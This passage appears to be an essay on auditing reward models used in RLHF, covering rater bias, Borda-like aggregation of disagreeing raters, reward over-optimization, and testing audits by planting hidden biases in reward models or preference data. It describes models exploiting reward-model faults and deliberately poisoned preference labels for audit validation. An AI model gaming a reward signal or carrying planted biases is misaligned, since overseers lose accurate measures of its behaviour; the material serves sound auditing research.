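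This is good evidence that the model captures something stable. It doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because a version with reversed values and a reversed planner would make the same predictions in every game. The researchers sensibly treated repeating an action as an error and caring about inequality as a value, but they decided this in advance rather than inferring it from the data.

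An auditor can state the assumption and then run an experiment. For example, one group of raters could choose between the replies as usual, while another group gets reference works, more time and a bonus for picking the correct reply. If the second group chooses the wrong but agreeable reply much less often, most of the preference for it was probably a mistake. This conclusion assumes that informed and careful choices are closer to people's values, which most people would accept. But the bonus could also make raters set aside a real preference for politeness, so it would be better to also test the extra time and information without the bonus.

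The same test would help with length bias. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that tired raters may default to preferring longer responses, a preference the reward model then learns. It suggests learning a model of such biases as an ambitious solution. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) changes the training objective to reduce the influence of biased judgements. Both approaches require someone to decide which judgements count as biased.

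The distinction matters when developers decide whether to correct the reward model. It doesn't affect what the chatbot learns, because training uses the score regardless of its source.

### When people disagree with one another

A reward model can misrepresent people even when none of them makes a mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues, cited in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, studied hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is.

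Suppose people compare a short, a medium and a long reply, and every pair appears equally often in the data. Sixty per cent rank them short, medium, long, from best to worst. The other 40% want more detail and rank them medium, long, short. The best-fitting scores are 0 for short, 0.31 for medium and −1.24 for long.

| Comparison | People's choices | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Short over medium | 60% | 42% |
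| Short over long | 60% | 78% |
| Medium over long | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers the short reply to each of the others, but the medium reply gets the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that this kind of training ranks replies by their average win rate against the alternatives, as a voting method called the Borda count does. The medium reply wins 70% of its comparisons on average, the short one 60% and the long one 20%.

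The medium reply may be a reasonable compromise, but the result depends on which alternatives the developers happened to include. Without the long reply, the short one would score 0.41 higher than the medium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes such a reward model as a hidden social welfare function, meaning that it balances different people's interests by a rule nobody openly chose.

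An auditor who fitted a theory to these scores would find a preference for medium-length replies, and the theory could have perfect fidelity. The auditor would see the problem only by comparing the scores with people's choices, either for each pair of replies or within separate groups of people.

Comparing groups is more realistic than auditing the reward model for each person. Chen and colleagues found that people differ in stable ways in how much they reward length. Length counted for less in the ratings of participants who had asked for brevity in written feedback, including feedback on previous conversations. But half of the participants had six or fewer conversations, too few to estimate individual weights well. Information about a person improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone together improved them by 1.11.

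Sodhi and colleagues compared reward models trained on the judgments of two groups, ordinary users and experts in OpenAI's policies. Their rubrics suggest that the users' model rewards accepting the user's premise and sounding confident, while the experts' model rewards accuracy and short refusals. But the two groups had also seen different prompts and replies. An auditor could measure how much the models differ on identical inputs by giving both the same controlled pairs. Both groups would have to judge those pairs to show whether the people differ too.

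### Replies that nobody audited

An audit covers only the replies the auditor thought to write. Training a chatbot against the reward model searches for high-scoring replies, and it can find ones quite different from those in the audit.

In the formula that Christian and colleagues use, training multiplies each reply's probability by exp(βr), where r is the reward model's score, so a rare reply with a mistakenly high score can quickly become common. Suppose a chatbot writes a strange kind of reply once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 points above everything else. Training raises its share to about 2% with a β of 1 and to 99.8% with a β of 2. A random sample of 10,000 replies from the original chatbot would probably contain no examples of it.

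Revel and colleagues cite work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on this problem, known as reward over-optimization. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized replies against a small model, the score it gave them kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

Sodhi and colleagues describe a reward model for web pages that favored a page for its stronger layout, even though some of the page's buttons were broken. An audit that tested only pages with working buttons would miss this fault, and a theory based on layout and content could fit the scores in that audit perfectly. Training a program on the reward model's scores would do little to make it produce working buttons.

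More complete lists of attributes would help, but no list covers everything that training might reinforce. A better safeguard is to repeat the audit on the chatbot's latest replies as training proceeds. Suppose the average score has risen by 6 points since training began and, according to the theory, more correct answers and better explanations account for 2 of them. The other 4 points come from something the theory leaves out. They could reflect a real improvement, but people should read the replies with the largest positive residuals before training continues.

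This check can miss a chatbot that learns to exploit an attribute the theory already includes, such as agreement, because the residuals may stay small while the replies get worse. So the auditor also needs to track how much each attribute contributes to the score and have people compare new replies with old ones.

### Testing the audit with planted biases

Nobody knows all the biases of a real reward model, so it is hard to tell what an audit has missed. To test an audit, researchers can plant a bias and see whether auditors who don't know about it find it.

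Christian and colleagues used a small version of this test to choose between measures of how two language models differ. They trained a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority, then checked which measure best recovered those words. They then used that measure to compare Llama and Gemma.

A larger test used 52 hidden reward-model biases. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that not every team of auditors succeeded, even after tens of hours of researchers' work. Its own method compares a language model's predictions before and after training and lists the words that have become more likely. On models with planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of those biases. These words give an auditor leads but don't measure how strong each bias is.

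To validate a fitted theory, researchers could add a known bonus to an existing reward model's scores, such as 1.2 points whenever a reply agrees with a self-described expert. Auditors would test the original and altered models without knowing which was which. The test would show whether they find the bias, whether their estimates of its size for the two models differ by about 1.2, and how often they report a difference that isn't there.

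But a bonus added from outside is unusually tidy. A more realistic test would plant the bias in the preference data and train a new reward model on that data. He and colleagues wrote biases into rejected replies to teach reward models to resist them. Researchers could instead write the bias into the worse reply of some pairs and label that reply as preferred. The planted labels should make up only part of the training data. Kocher and colleagues cite research showing that models trained on a single narrow topic are unrealistically easy to identify, and found that mixing in ordinary text made identification harder for an existing method.

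With a newly trained model, the researchers no longer know the exact size of the bias, because the network may learn it only partly or apply it in cases they didn't intend. They could estimate it by training several pairs of models, one with the planted labels and one without, and comparing their scores on a large set of replies that the auditors never see. They should also plant some interactions, like the one between agreement and expertise, because an audit that finds only simple biases would have missed the fault in the invented example. A good result would still apply only to the kinds of bias they planted.
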